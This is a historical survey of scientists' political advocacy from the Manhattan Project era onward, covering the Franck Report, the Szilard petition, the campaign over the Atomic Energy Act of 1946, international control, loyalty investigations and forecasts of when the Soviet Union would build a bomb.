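# Scientists' movements and expert-led advocacy, from the atomic scientists to the Union of Concerned Scientists

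## Scientists as political advocates: organisations, methods and terms

Expert-led advocacy is campaigning by people who claim a hearing mainly because of their technical knowledge. A continuous tradition of it began in the United States in 1945, when scientists who had built the atomic bomb tried to change their government's plans for it. Later campaigns addressed radioactive fallout, missile defence, reactor safety and the climatic effects of nuclear war, and since 2023 AI researchers have issued public warnings about their own field. Some historians and participants credit scientists in the nuclear campaigns with helping to bring about several treaties, while others see a long run of defeats.

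### Why scientists entered politics in 1945

The scientists in the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that produced the atomic bomb, had time to think about the weapon before the public had heard of it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr did much to start them thinking. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) recounts that Bohr visited the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, foresaw an arms race with the Soviet Union and discussed it at length with his colleagues. In 1944 he took his concerns to Churchill and Roosevelt. Roosevelt showed interest in talking to Stalin about the bomb, but Churchill vetoed the idea.

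A year later James Franck and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory sent the Secretary of War a memorandum, the *Franck Report* (1945). They wrote as a small group of citizens who happened to know of a "grave danger" unknown to the rest of mankind, and they thought this knowledge put them under an obligation, though they did not "presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". They argued that science had often supplied a defence against the weapons it made possible but could promise none against nuclear weapons, so protection would have to come from agreements between states. They asked the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before any use against Japan.

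The atomic scientists understood the blast and what it would do to a city but knew less about the radiation, according to a former director of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in an interview held by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Their technical knowledge also did not settle the political question. Four of the Manhattan Project's leading physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, knew at least as much about the bomb as Franck's group, but when the Secretary of War's committee asked them whether a demonstration could end the war, they replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

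The bombing of Hiroshima ended the secrecy, and the scientists could address the public. In October 1945 two of the Chicago group, Eugene Rabinowitch and John Simpson, argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral duty to warn citizens and policy makers. The following year Albert Einstein announced an Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, whose members wrote of their "inescapable responsibility" to explain atomic energy to their fellow citizens (quoted in Mian, Prager and von Hippel, *Once More Into the Breach*, 2021).

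### Four organisations

Younger scientists from the Manhattan Project's laboratories founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November 1945 and soon renamed it the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). They sent representatives to Washington, opened a small office with volunteer staff, and talked to members of Congress and journalists. FAS had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its *Our History*.

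Rabinowitch, Simpson, Hyman Goldsmith and other Chicago scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1945 (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2017). The first issue came out on 10 December, and a $10,000 gift from the university's chancellor helped pay for it, according to the *University of Chicago Magazine*. The *Bulletin* publishes expert analysis for readers outside the field, and since 1947 it has used the Doomsday Clock, a clock face set close to midnight, to signal global danger.

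The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs take their name from the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in July 1957. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat were the chief organisers. Participants attend as individuals, not as delegates of their governments, and mostly talk off the record.

Scientists and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) in 1969. Its *History* names Henry Kendall and Kurt Gottfried among the founders. UCS examines government policy on technical subjects and brings scientists together with other campaigners.

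### Bombs, fallout and arms control

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms, either uranium or plutonium. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei, and this chain reaction is over in about a millionth of a second. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission bomb to heat and compress heavy forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, which can release far more energy.

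Weapons designers express the energy of an explosion, its yield, as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million. Franck's group expected a bomb of about 20 kilotons, enough to destroy some three square miles of a city. The American hydrogen bomb test code-named Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific in 1954, had a yield of 15 megatons, 750 times as much. The radius of destruction by blast increases roughly as the cube root of the yield, so a bomb 750 times as powerful flattens only about 80 times the area.

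Fallout is radioactive material that returns to the ground after a nuclear explosion. Some of it lands soon afterwards, downwind of the explosion, as it did on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and on a Japanese fishing boat after the Bravo test. Von Hippel notes that in large tests, roughly half of the radioactivity rose into the stratosphere and slowly came down over the whole globe. A remote test could therefore expose people who lived far from it.

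Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. Before any atomic bomb had gone off, Franck's group considered whether the United States might arm so fast that "no other nations would think of attacking us from fear of overwhelming retaliation". They doubted this would work, because atomic warfare favoured the attacker more than any other kind did, and a rival who feared falling behind might be tempted to strike first. Later strategists worried about the same temptation when they wrote about strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by building more weapons.

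Arms control limits weapons by agreement, while disarmament aims to eliminate them. Both depend on checking that the other side complies, which gives scientists a natural place in the negotiations. The *Franck Report* already described two such checks. Inspectors could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to make explosives, or they could allow unlimited production and account for every pound mined. Rationing would be simpler but would rule out nuclear power, and accounting would require more trust.

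Track II diplomacy consists of unofficial talks between citizens of rival states who have access to their governments. Bohr suggested something similar in a 1944 letter to Roosevelt, writing that personal connections between scientists of different nations might offer a first, unofficial contact. Pugwash uses the term for its own work. The method relies on discretion. Participants can propose an idea without committing their governments to it, then report the answer at home. British Pugwash (2025) describes the meetings as channels to the highest levels of government.

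### The inside route and the public route

Scientists who want to change policy can take an inside route, through advisory posts, private briefings and testimony, or a public route, through the press, petitions, protest and elections. Writing in *Science*, Von Hippel and Primack (1972) drew much the same distinction between "insiders", who advised executive branch officials, and "outsiders", who took issues to the public and Congress. They added that one person could be both at different times. Congressional testimony has elements of both routes because it puts an expert in front of lawmakers, as a briefing does, but usually in public and often against the administration's wishes.

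The inside route, advising government from within, gives scientists access to secret information and to the people who decide. Many elite physicists took it after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* traces their efforts for arms control up to the test ban treaty of 1963. The drawback is that officials control whether the advice is made public. Von Hippel and Primack illustrated this with the supersonic transport, an airliner that the US government was helping to develop. The programme's director told a congressional committee that, in the opinion of the government's scientific advisers, there was no evidence that the aircraft was likely to do significant environmental harm. But a panel reviewing the project for President Nixon had concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected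 would find the sonic boom intolerable. The panel's report came out eight months after it was finished, and only because a congressman pressed hard for it.

Advisers can also yield to political pressure. In 1969 the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare banned cyclamates, a family of artificial sweeteners, from food because they caused cancer in animals, but allowed their sale as drugs for diabetes and obesity. He then convened an advisory committee, which endorsed his decision. After a damaging congressional investigation, the same committee met again with essentially no new evidence and found no acceptable proof that the drugs worked. Primack and von Hippel returned to the problem in *Advice and Dissent* (1974), complaining that the ethical rules proposed for government advisers resembled those for lawyers, who protect a client, when advisers' first loyalty should be to the nation.

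A scientist can also combine confidential advice to government with public advocacy. The physicist Richard Garwin belonged to the President's Science Advisory Committee, which advised US presidents from 1957 to 1973, and chaired a secret review of the supersonic transport. When Congress invited him to testify, he criticised the aircraft in his own name and relied only on published sources. He compared himself to a lawyer with many clients, who may serve them all as long as he does not share one client's confidences with another.

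Scientists who appeal to the public face different difficulties. In "When Outsiders Can Be Effective", a chapter of their 1974 book, Primack and von Hippel concluded that the outcome of hard fights depended on timing, a suitable forum, and whether ordinary middle-class people saw a danger to themselves. The physicist William Shurcliff made people see the supersonic transport as such a danger by pointing out that each flight across the country would annoy everyone in a strip some fifty miles wide. Where the public did not feel threatened, scientists could use courts and official hearings instead. Half a dozen scientists organised the Environmental Defense Fund's legal campaign against the pesticide DDT, and more than a hundred expert witnesses supported them.

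Outsiders also have to show why anyone should believe them over the government's experts. Some relied on the reputation of a recognised institution. UCS quoted studies funded by the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Primack and von Hippel proposed that such advocates should state the technical grounds for any political position and be as accurate in public statements as in scientific work. They thought that exaggerators were surprisingly rare, since a scientist who misrepresents the facts risks the censure of colleagues. Both men were advocates themselves, however, and their reasoning assumes that colleagues notice misrepresentations.

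The scientists who founded the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) had already lost patience with advising the government privately. The UCS *Founding Document* (1968), the faculty statement that led to the group's creation, refers to a handful of eminent men who had "tried but largely failed to stem the tide from within the government".

### The range of positions among Cold War scientists

Scientists differed in their aims and in the kinds of argument they thought proper, as well as in their choice of route. The historian Paul Rubinson arranges American scientists of the 1950s and 1960s along a political spectrum in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse (2020), *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*.

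He places the scientists of the weapons laboratories at one end, above all the physicist Edward Teller, who held that nuclear deterrence offered the best chance of winning the Cold War and regarded arms control as appeasement. The government advisers of PSAC were nearer the centre. They encouraged Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy to negotiate with the Soviet Union, but always in technical terms and on the ground that an agreement would make the country safer. Groups that presented themselves as neutral informers were a little to their left. The St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information, under the biologist Barry Commoner, contradicted the AEC by telling the public that fallout was dangerous, but kept a strictly non-partisan image. The moral campaigners were furthest to the left. The chemist Linus Pauling picketed, petitioned and sued the government because he thought nuclear weapons wrong,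 and opponents in Congress and the press portrayed him as a communist sympathiser.

Pugwash does not fit on this line, as Rubinson himself says, since both Pauling and members of PSAC's circle attended its meetings. The scheme also combines a scientist's politics, employer and style of argument, which need not coincide. It still helps show how officials could answer each group. In his dissertation, *Containing Science* (2008), Rubinson argues that the government questioned the loyalty of some scientists who gave moral reasons for ending the arms race, and countered those who gave technical reasons by promoting the equally technical objections of pro-nuclear scientists. Such opponents become counter-mobilised experts when they organise against the claims of other scientist advocates. The public then sees scientists disagreeing with one another rather than correcting officials, and few laymen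 can tell which side has the better case.

Rubinson adds that seeing themselves as objective and apolitical held the scientists back. An advocate who claims authority only as a technical expert has little left to say once the technical questions are settled or an equally qualified expert disagrees.

### Judging influence and credibility

Four questions make it possible to compare campaigns as different as these:

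- What did the scientists ask for, according to what they wrote at the time?
- What did they obtain, whether a law, a treaty, a cancelled programme or only a hearing?
- What other causes were pushing in the same direction?
- What happened to the advocates' standing with officials, with fellow scientists and with the public?

The question about other causes is the hardest, because answering it means estimating counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the advocates. In the case of the supersonic transport, Bo Lundberg and other critics had denounced the aircraft for years with little apparent effect, until the environmental movement of the late 1960s adopted it as a symbol and made use of the documentation they had already prepared. The critics would probably have gone on being ignored without the movement, but the movement would have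 had a weaker case, or perhaps a different target, without the critics, so it is too simple to say that either of them stopped the aircraft.

Credibility is an audience's readiness to believe an advocate, so it has to be judged separately for each audience. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Linus Pauling and questioned him about whether communists had helped with his petition against nuclear testing, which thousands of scientists had signed. Three years later he received the Nobel Peace Prize.

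Proof of influence is scarce, partly because much of the evidence is inaccessible. Governments keep advisers' reports secret and seldom record why a minister changed his mind, and participants in private talks promise discretion. Existing accounts come largely from people with a stake in them. Kraft and Sachse observe that the basic story of Pugwash rests on earlier accounts by participants and biographies of its leading figures, which highlight its successes. They add that historians still only partly understand how it worked across borders.

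*Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025) draws on more than 40 interviews with activists, researchers and funders, and finds that they disagreed about what impact meant. For some it was a treaty, for others a change in the terms of debate, or simply being included in discussions. People connected with the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons thought the movement had done very well, although no state had disarmed because of the treaty. Many American and Western European campaigners, who looked for agreements between the nuclear powers, thought the movement had failed. Patricia Lewis of the research institute Chatham House told the project that impact is hard to talk about because "it's never just you, right?"

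The histories show the same disagreement about how to measure success. In a dissertation, Rubinson judges scientists against the goal of nuclear disarmament and finds "consistent defeat". Von Hippel looks at particular decisions, such as the limits on missile defence, and finds several successes. These opposite conclusions can both rest on accurate accounts of the events.

Researchers also study famous successes more than forgotten failures. Von Hippel and Primack concluded from their case studies that a few persistent and skilful scientists could be "surprisingly effective" when circumstances favoured them. Case studies can show that this sometimes happens, but estimating how often requires also counting the scientists who were just as persistent and failed. Within a single case, the most useful evidence that scientists influenced a decision is a document an official wrote beforehand that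 gives their argument as a reason for it. A campaigner's memoir written twenty years later is much weaker evidence, even when it is honest.

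## The 1945–1947 campaign over who would control atomic energy

Between October 1945 and August 1946, scientists from the Manhattan Project helped stop a War Department bill on atomic energy and win a law that put civilians in charge. Most of them wanted international control of the atom even more, but did not get it. Both efforts followed two failed attempts, in the summer of 1945, to influence how the government would use the first bombs.

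### Two wartime appeals

On 2 June 1945 Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, briefed his staff on the conclusions of the Interim Committee, Secretary of War Henry Stimson's advisory group on the bomb. The briefing prompted James Franck's committee to write the *Franck Report*, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted it in little over a week. He later credited its emphasis on not bombing Japan to Franck and to Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction.

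The group opposed a surprise attack whether or not an international agreement was possible. It argued that an attack would destroy the trust an agreement required. If no agreement was possible, an attack would start an arms race early, and the United States would do better to wait perhaps five or six years, until it had a substantial stockpile. The group expected some people to say that taxpayers deserved a return on the money already spent. It answered that the public opposed using poison gas even to shorten the war, although the army had plenty of it.

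The four physicists who rejected a demonstration were the Interim Committee's scientific panel: Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. In their reply, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, they also said they had no special competence in political or military problems. Von Hippel points out that the committee had asked them only about making Japan surrender, not about the Soviet reaction, which had been the main worry of Franck's group.

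Szilard then appealed to the President in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). He conceded that atomic attacks might be effective but argued that Germany's defeat had removed the danger that justified building the bomb. He argued that the United States should not use it unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues signed with him on 17 July. In *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), Szilard had explained that the petition made a purely moral case because a short petition could not deal properly with arguments from expediency.

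Szilard had to submit the petition through the officials he wanted overruled. He gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. Groves kept it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Szilard had expected to fail, but he explained in a passage quoted in an Oak Ridge signer's memoir at Indiana University that he wanted scientists to go on record against bombing cities. Someone later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and noted when each had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, though the lists alone do not prove it.

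### The May-Johnson bill

After Hiroshima, scientists formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, but for two months they kept quiet in public at the War Department's request. This public silence ended on 3 October 1945, when Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had drafted (Drueding, 2004, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*). Truman endorsed it the same day.

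The bill provided for a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy who could both be military officers. The commission would take custody of all ores, plants, patents and technical information, and would have full power over fission research at any scale. It could also declare any information secret at the source. Drueding, who relies on Alice Kimball Smith's standard history, gives maximum penalties of $100,000 and ten years in prison for breaking the security rules, and $300,000 and thirty years for deliberate betrayal. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* puts the prison term for sharing information at five years.

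The bill neither required nor forbade military appointments, so Drueding does not regard it as an open power grab by the army. Scientists at Chicago were more suspicious. Herbert Anderson, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, reported that they expected an army man as administrator, a navy man as deputy, and commissioners too busy elsewhere to take much responsibility.

The scientists also objected that the bill made no allowance for an international agreement and barely mentioned peaceful uses. Howard Curtis of Oak Ridge thought a foreign scientist would read it as a sign that America was preparing to bomb his country. Others argued that secrecy would slow research and leave voters unable to judge what the government was doing. The scientists had a personal interest too, since they could go to prison for an indiscreet conversation.

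May had scheduled only one day of hearings, on 9 October, with witnesses who favored the bill. Two days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram, intended for publication, that praised the bill as the product of experienced consideration. Anderson wrote that his confidence in these leaders was shaken and that he believed the War Department had duped them. At Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had let cleared scientists discuss one another's work freely, many accepted his assurance that he was improving the bill in private. The army had kept research groups at Chicago and Oak Ridge strictly apart, and the scientists there trusted it much less.

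### Lobbying Congress

By 15 October several scientists were working out of the Wardman Park Hotel in Washington. Their protests led May to concede a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard and Anderson testified against the bill, and Compton criticised its security provisions. Oppenheimer still supported it, with an amendment to protect research, although he told a congressional committee that "you could do almost anything under that bill".

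TIME's *The Atomic Age* said the scientists were acting like "the world's guilty men" and reported that some talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. Their protests flooded the House Military Affairs Committee, which began to overhaul the bill.

By the end of October, scientists from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to form the federation that became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The 23 delegates at its office in November had one secretary, and only six of the delegates were 35 or older. About 3,000 scientists took part in the wider movement, according to Briggle's *Federation of American Scientists*, and roughly nine in ten of the Manhattan Project's scientists supported the federation's mission. Lawrence, however, discouraged scientists from joining organisations with non-scientific aims.

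Three thousand scientists had little influence as a voting bloc, but they found much larger allies. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, all publicly supported civilian control.

Truman changed his mind after John Snyder, director of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, sent him an analysis of the bill. Snyder faulted it for, among other things, neglecting peaceful research, and advised that a good law should draw on scientific expertise, according to the National WWII Museum. This is fairly strong evidence that the scientists' case reached the President through an official who accepted it. But the War Department had also sent the bill to Congress without clearing it with the Bureau of the Budget or other departments, which may have had their own reasons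 to object.

### The McMahon bill and the spy scare

Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut became chairman of a new Special Committee on Atomic Energy and chose the physicist Edward Condon, a leading figure in the movement, as its scientific adviser. The senators spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics.

Groves told the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) on 28 November that he too wanted a commission independent of every existing agency and subject only to Congress and the President. The two sides therefore agreed that there should be a commission but disagreed about who would sit on it, who would hold the bombs and what scientists could publish. Groves also said that radiation had harmed only people exposed at the instant of the explosion, and that doctors called it "a very pleasant way to die". His claims about radiation gave the committee good reason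 to want technical advice from outside the War Department.

McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December. It provided for full-time civilian commissioners who would also have custody of the weapons. Groves thought its security provisions were weak, wanted a larger military role, and argued that part-time posts would attract more eminent people, according to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*.

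Early in 1946 a Washington columnist reported that the Soviet Union was after atomic secrets, and Canada arrested suspected members of a Soviet spy ring. The historian Gregg Herken suggests in the chapter nine notes of *Brotherhood of the Bomb* that Groves may have been the columnist's source. The story helped those who wanted tighter control, and scientists who resisted changes to the McMahon bill now risked being taken for spies.

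Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan proposed an amendment creating a military liaison committee to work with the commission. His first version covered anything the committee's officers considered relevant to national defence, but after public protests he narrowed it to military applications of atomic energy. The Senate approved the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army on 1 January 1947.

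The scientists had won a commission of five full-time civilians that controlled both fissionable material and weapons. The President could still order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, and only one of the first five commissioners, Robert Bacher, was a physicist.

The scientists lost on secrecy. McMahon's December draft had promised the free dissemination of basic scientific information, but according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, Congress removed the whole section. The Act instead made information about weapons and fissionable material secret unless the commission chose to release it. The National WWII Museum credits the scientists with getting the limits on sharing discoveries relaxed, which is hard to reconcile with that deletion.

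Civilian control also changed less in practice than some campaigners had hoped. In a 1948 letter quoted in Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, Louis Ridenour, a scientist who had campaigned for the McMahon bill, complained that the commission was reluctant to do anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces".

### International control

Drueding calls international control the goal that the scientists most wanted and least understood how to pursue. At first they had access to government. In 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired its board of consultants, which included Oppenheimer.

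The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the consultants completed in March, rejected a treaty that depended on inspectors because it would need a great many of them, and the policing and auditing would not attract scientists able to do it well. The consultants instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium and run the dangerous plants. Any nation that operated its own separation plant would then be breaking the rules, so an inspector would not have to prove what the plant was for.

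The plan had a technical weakness. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel, altering it so that a country would need time to make it usable in weapons, which would give other states warning. Herken's Brotherhood of the Bomb notes that a later group of scientists, including Oppenheimer, concluded that it would be unwise to count on even a year's delay.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch told a colleague that he had dropped the scientists because he already knew enough about the bomb: "It went boom and it killed millions of people." He threatened to resign unless Truman accepted his revisions. Under the Baruch Plan of June 1946, no country could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted a ban on the weapons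 first and refused to give up the veto.

Oppenheimer had privately predicted that ten countries would support a report and two would not, and that the Soviet Union would then veto it, which Americans would take as proof of warlike intentions. Lilienthal attributed this to "nerves". At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan with ten members in favour and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstaining. The negotiations dragged on without result.

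Baruch's changes made it easier for Moscow to refuse, but the consultants' original version would probably have failed too. According to von Hippel, Stalin raised the priority of the Soviet bomb project after Hiroshima and reportedly told its leaders that the balance had been destroyed. He had little reason to hand that project to an international authority while only the Americans had bombs.

Some scientists wanted to go further than either plan. In November 1945 four men at Oak Ridge, John Balderston, Dieter Gruen, W. J. McLean and David Wehmeyer, began writing to 154 leading figures in science, culture and politics, most of them American or British. They argued that only a world government could keep the peace and that nations would have to surrender their armies and their power to declare war. They asked whether to create such a government at once or let the United Nations grow into one.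 More than 100 people replied, and the group compiled a report in 1947, according to an archival study in Inkstick. The scientists were relying less on their expertise here, because it covered the lack of any defence against the bomb but not how to persuade states to give up their armies.

### The campaign of fear and the opinion surveys

The scientists also tried to build public support. FAS assembled the paperback *One World or None*, which sold more than 100,000 copies in 1946, according to PeaceVoice's *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, formed that May, raised money for the movement. The New York Times' *Atomic Education Urged by Einstein* (1946) reported his first appeal, a telegram to several hundred prominent Americans that asked for $200,000. By November the target was $1 million. In a January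 1947 letter, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists (1947) told potential donors that "there is no secret and there is no defense".

FAS's chairman, William Higinbotham, meanwhile asked the advertising industry for help. From late summer 1946, radio announcers read warnings about the bomb on popular programmes such as *Quiz Kids* and Bob Hope's show. One told listeners that they were sitting on "a keg of dynamite", which was ignorance. In *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans About Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Melillo (2023) argues that the campaign failed because it frightened people without giving them anything to do beyond staying informed and forming discussion groups. The scientists could not afford the pamphlet that would have explained more.

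The public had been hard to persuade from the start. In October 1945 the American Institute of Public Opinion found that only 17 per cent of Americans wanted the UN Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs. When it asked that month about the most important problem for the coming year, 2 per cent named control of the bomb and 42 per cent named jobs.

The best evidence comes from national surveys in June and August 1946, before and after the navy's atomic tests at Bikini. Eberhart (1947) reported the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Although 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the bomb, half said they were not at all worried about it and only a quarter admitted to being worried. A third could not say, even in general terms, what the United Nations was for. Those who could were overwhelmingly against giving it control of the bomb, mostly because they thought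 this would give away the secret.

Only one in seven of the people who were unworried about the bomb said that it posed no threat, so ignorance of the danger does not explain their calm. Others said that worrying was useless, or that they left the matter to the government. One apple picker, who earned a dollar a bushel, saw no reason to think about it. More than a third of Americans expected the country to develop a defence before others had the bomb. They often believed that the scientists who had invented the bomb could also invent protection against it, so the scientists' prestige weakened their message.

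Eberhart also found that warnings could reassure people, because many reasoned that such a terrible weapon would make any government afraid to start a war. She doubted that people would become much more concerned if they were simply told again that other countries could build the bomb and that no defence existed. Her surveys show that a year of intense publicity had made the bomb familiar without making many people anxious about it. They did not measure the effect of the radio campaign, which had barely begun in August.

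### Explaining one success and one failure

Melillo traces the failure to achieve international control partly to a meeting on 25 October 1945, when Oppenheimer told Truman that he had blood on his own hands. Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist". Melillo argues that this setback drove the scientists to appeal to the public, and that a better campaign might have pushed Truman to negotiate further. But the scientists had already been lobbying Congress and the press for two weeks before the meeting. A more worried American public would also have done little to change Stalin's choices, and Drueding likewise concludes that domestic support could not sway foreign leaders.

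The scientists succeeded at home partly because they had a particular bill to oppose and organised allies who could put pressure on Congress. Voters could support civilian control of the military, an American tradition, without knowing any physics. The scientists' opponents also made mistakes, above all the one-day hearing, which gave the scientists a grievance that any congressman could understand. And Congress could settle the matter alone, whereas international control needed Soviet consent. Public alarm does not explain the success, since most people were not alarmed.

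Without the younger scientists' protest, the May-Johnson bill would probably have passed in some form before the end of the year. In early October the President, the War Department and three of the four members of the scientific panel supported it, and May wanted to pass it quickly. The scientists' influence on the final Act is harder to establish, because Groves also wanted an independent commission and Congress added the secrecy rules against the scientists' wishes. They most plausibly gained civilian commissioners, civilian custody of the bombs and months of public debate.

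### Decline, loyalty investigations and the Oppenheimer hearing

After the Act passed, public interest faded, many scientists went back to research and teaching, and money ran short. Harold Urey's correspondence, including letters from Hanszen and Higinbotham (1947), contains a refusal to organise a fund-raising group in Houston and a complaint from Berkeley that lack of funds had made efficient work impossible. In July 1947 TIME's *Atomic Age* (1947) reported that Einstein's committee was unhappy with its first year. Urey said that the UN talks had made no progress and would make none. The committee called for a world government, saying that "nothing less is realistic".

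FAS later lost most of its local chapters. Briggle counts about thirty in the 1950s and two by 1970. FAS's annual budget had fallen to roughly $7,000 by 1969.

Suspicion of communism had reached the movement before the Act passed. Higinbotham met FBI agents every week in a Washington coffee shop and briefed them on the National Committee on Atomic Information, an allied group that the Bureau suspected of communist links. In the summer of 1946 the committee's executive dismissed its head, Daniel Melcher. The executive denied any political motive, but Drueding concludes from FBI files that it wanted to remove possible communist influence.

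From 1947, scientists with left-wing connections found it harder to get the security clearances they needed for their work. The House Committee on Un-American Activities accused Condon, by then head of the National Bureau of Standards, of associating with spies. Nobody ever found him guilty of anything, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career. The movement grew more cautious and, in internal memos, told members to separate political opinions from scientific facts. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the wartime British team at Los Alamos, confessed to passing the design of the Nagasaki bomb to the Soviet Union. According to von Hippel, the FBI then watched arms control advocates closely.

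Oppenheimer had never joined the movement and had tried to quiet its protests, but he became the best-known casualty. In 1946 the FBI had questioned him about a wartime approach by his friend Haakon Chevalier about passing information to the Soviet Union, and the Justice Department had declined to prosecute. By 1953 he had also made enemies by advising against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. That December the AEC, now under Lewis Strauss, suspended his clearance. After a closed hearing in the spring of 1954, a three-man board found him loyal but recommended, two to one, against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed, four to one, ending his career as a government adviser.

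Briggle argues that the decision weakened scientists politically by attacking their reputation for trustworthiness and independence. But many physicists sided with Oppenheimer and shunned Teller, who had testified against him.

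## What atomic scientists predicted about the arms race, and what happened

In April 1948, Oppenheimer wrote that the Soviet Union would not have an atomic bomb "for a long time to come". It tested one sixteen months later, on 29 August 1949. When he had to account for the forecast at the 1954 hearing that ended his career as a government adviser, he said, "This was a bad guess." The atomic scientists had argued that they should be heard because they understood the bomb better than officials did, and their forecasts help show the extent of that understanding.

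### When the Soviet Union would have a bomb

While only the United States had the bomb, American scientists, soldiers and politicians estimated when the Soviet Union would build one. The historian Michael Gordin collects their estimates in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Steury (2005) traces the CIA's estimates over the same period in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. The table lists the main estimates and the date each implied.

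| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Terms | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–1955 |
| Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years, depending on effort and secrecy | 1950–1965 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years in complete secrecy, probably 20 | 1960–1965 |
| Senator Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years to "work out this atom science" | 1947 |
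| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 | 1950–1953 |
| Compton | May 1948 | At least 4 years, and possibly not before 1970 | 1952 or later |
| Groves | June 1948 | At least 10 years from Japan's surrender | 1955 or later |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 1953 |

Almost everyone expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb later than it did. Szilard and the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted dates about two years too late, and the CIA predicted one about four years too late. The agency repeated its estimate of mid-1953 in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

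Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, gives Groves's prediction as 20 years, but Groves attached that figure to a programme run in complete secrecy, and he had given much shorter ranges in the two months before. His pessimism about Soviet industry came from American manufacturers. In May 1945 an official of the chemical company DuPont told him that workers at a plant it had built in Moscow were so unskilled that they let machinery "pound itself to death". On 1 June four industrialists gave the Interim Committee estimates. DuPont's president thought the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the one at Hanford, even if it had the basic plans. A vice president of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for a plant to separate uranium by gas diffusion. The shorter estimate was the relevant one, because a country needs only one of these routes for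 its first bomb and the Soviet Union used plutonium.

Bethe and Seitz published their estimate in FAS's paperback *One World or None*. They considered the incentive to build a bomb, scientific talent, technical ability, starting point and access to uranium of Russia, France, China, Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina, which they thought might work with its neighbours. They estimated that building a bomb would take five years. The Manhattan Project had taken about three and a half. Many of its physicists had also met leading Soviet physicists between the wars and considered them as capable as anyone at Los Alamos.

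Gordin thinks the physicists came closer partly by luck. The obstacles Groves listed were real, and ruined factories and a shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet project more than physics did. But Stalin could take industrial equipment from Eastern Europe and starve the civilian economy to supply the project, and none of the forecasters allowed for that. The physicists had underrated the industrial problem, but Stalin's methods made it less important than it would have been elsewhere.

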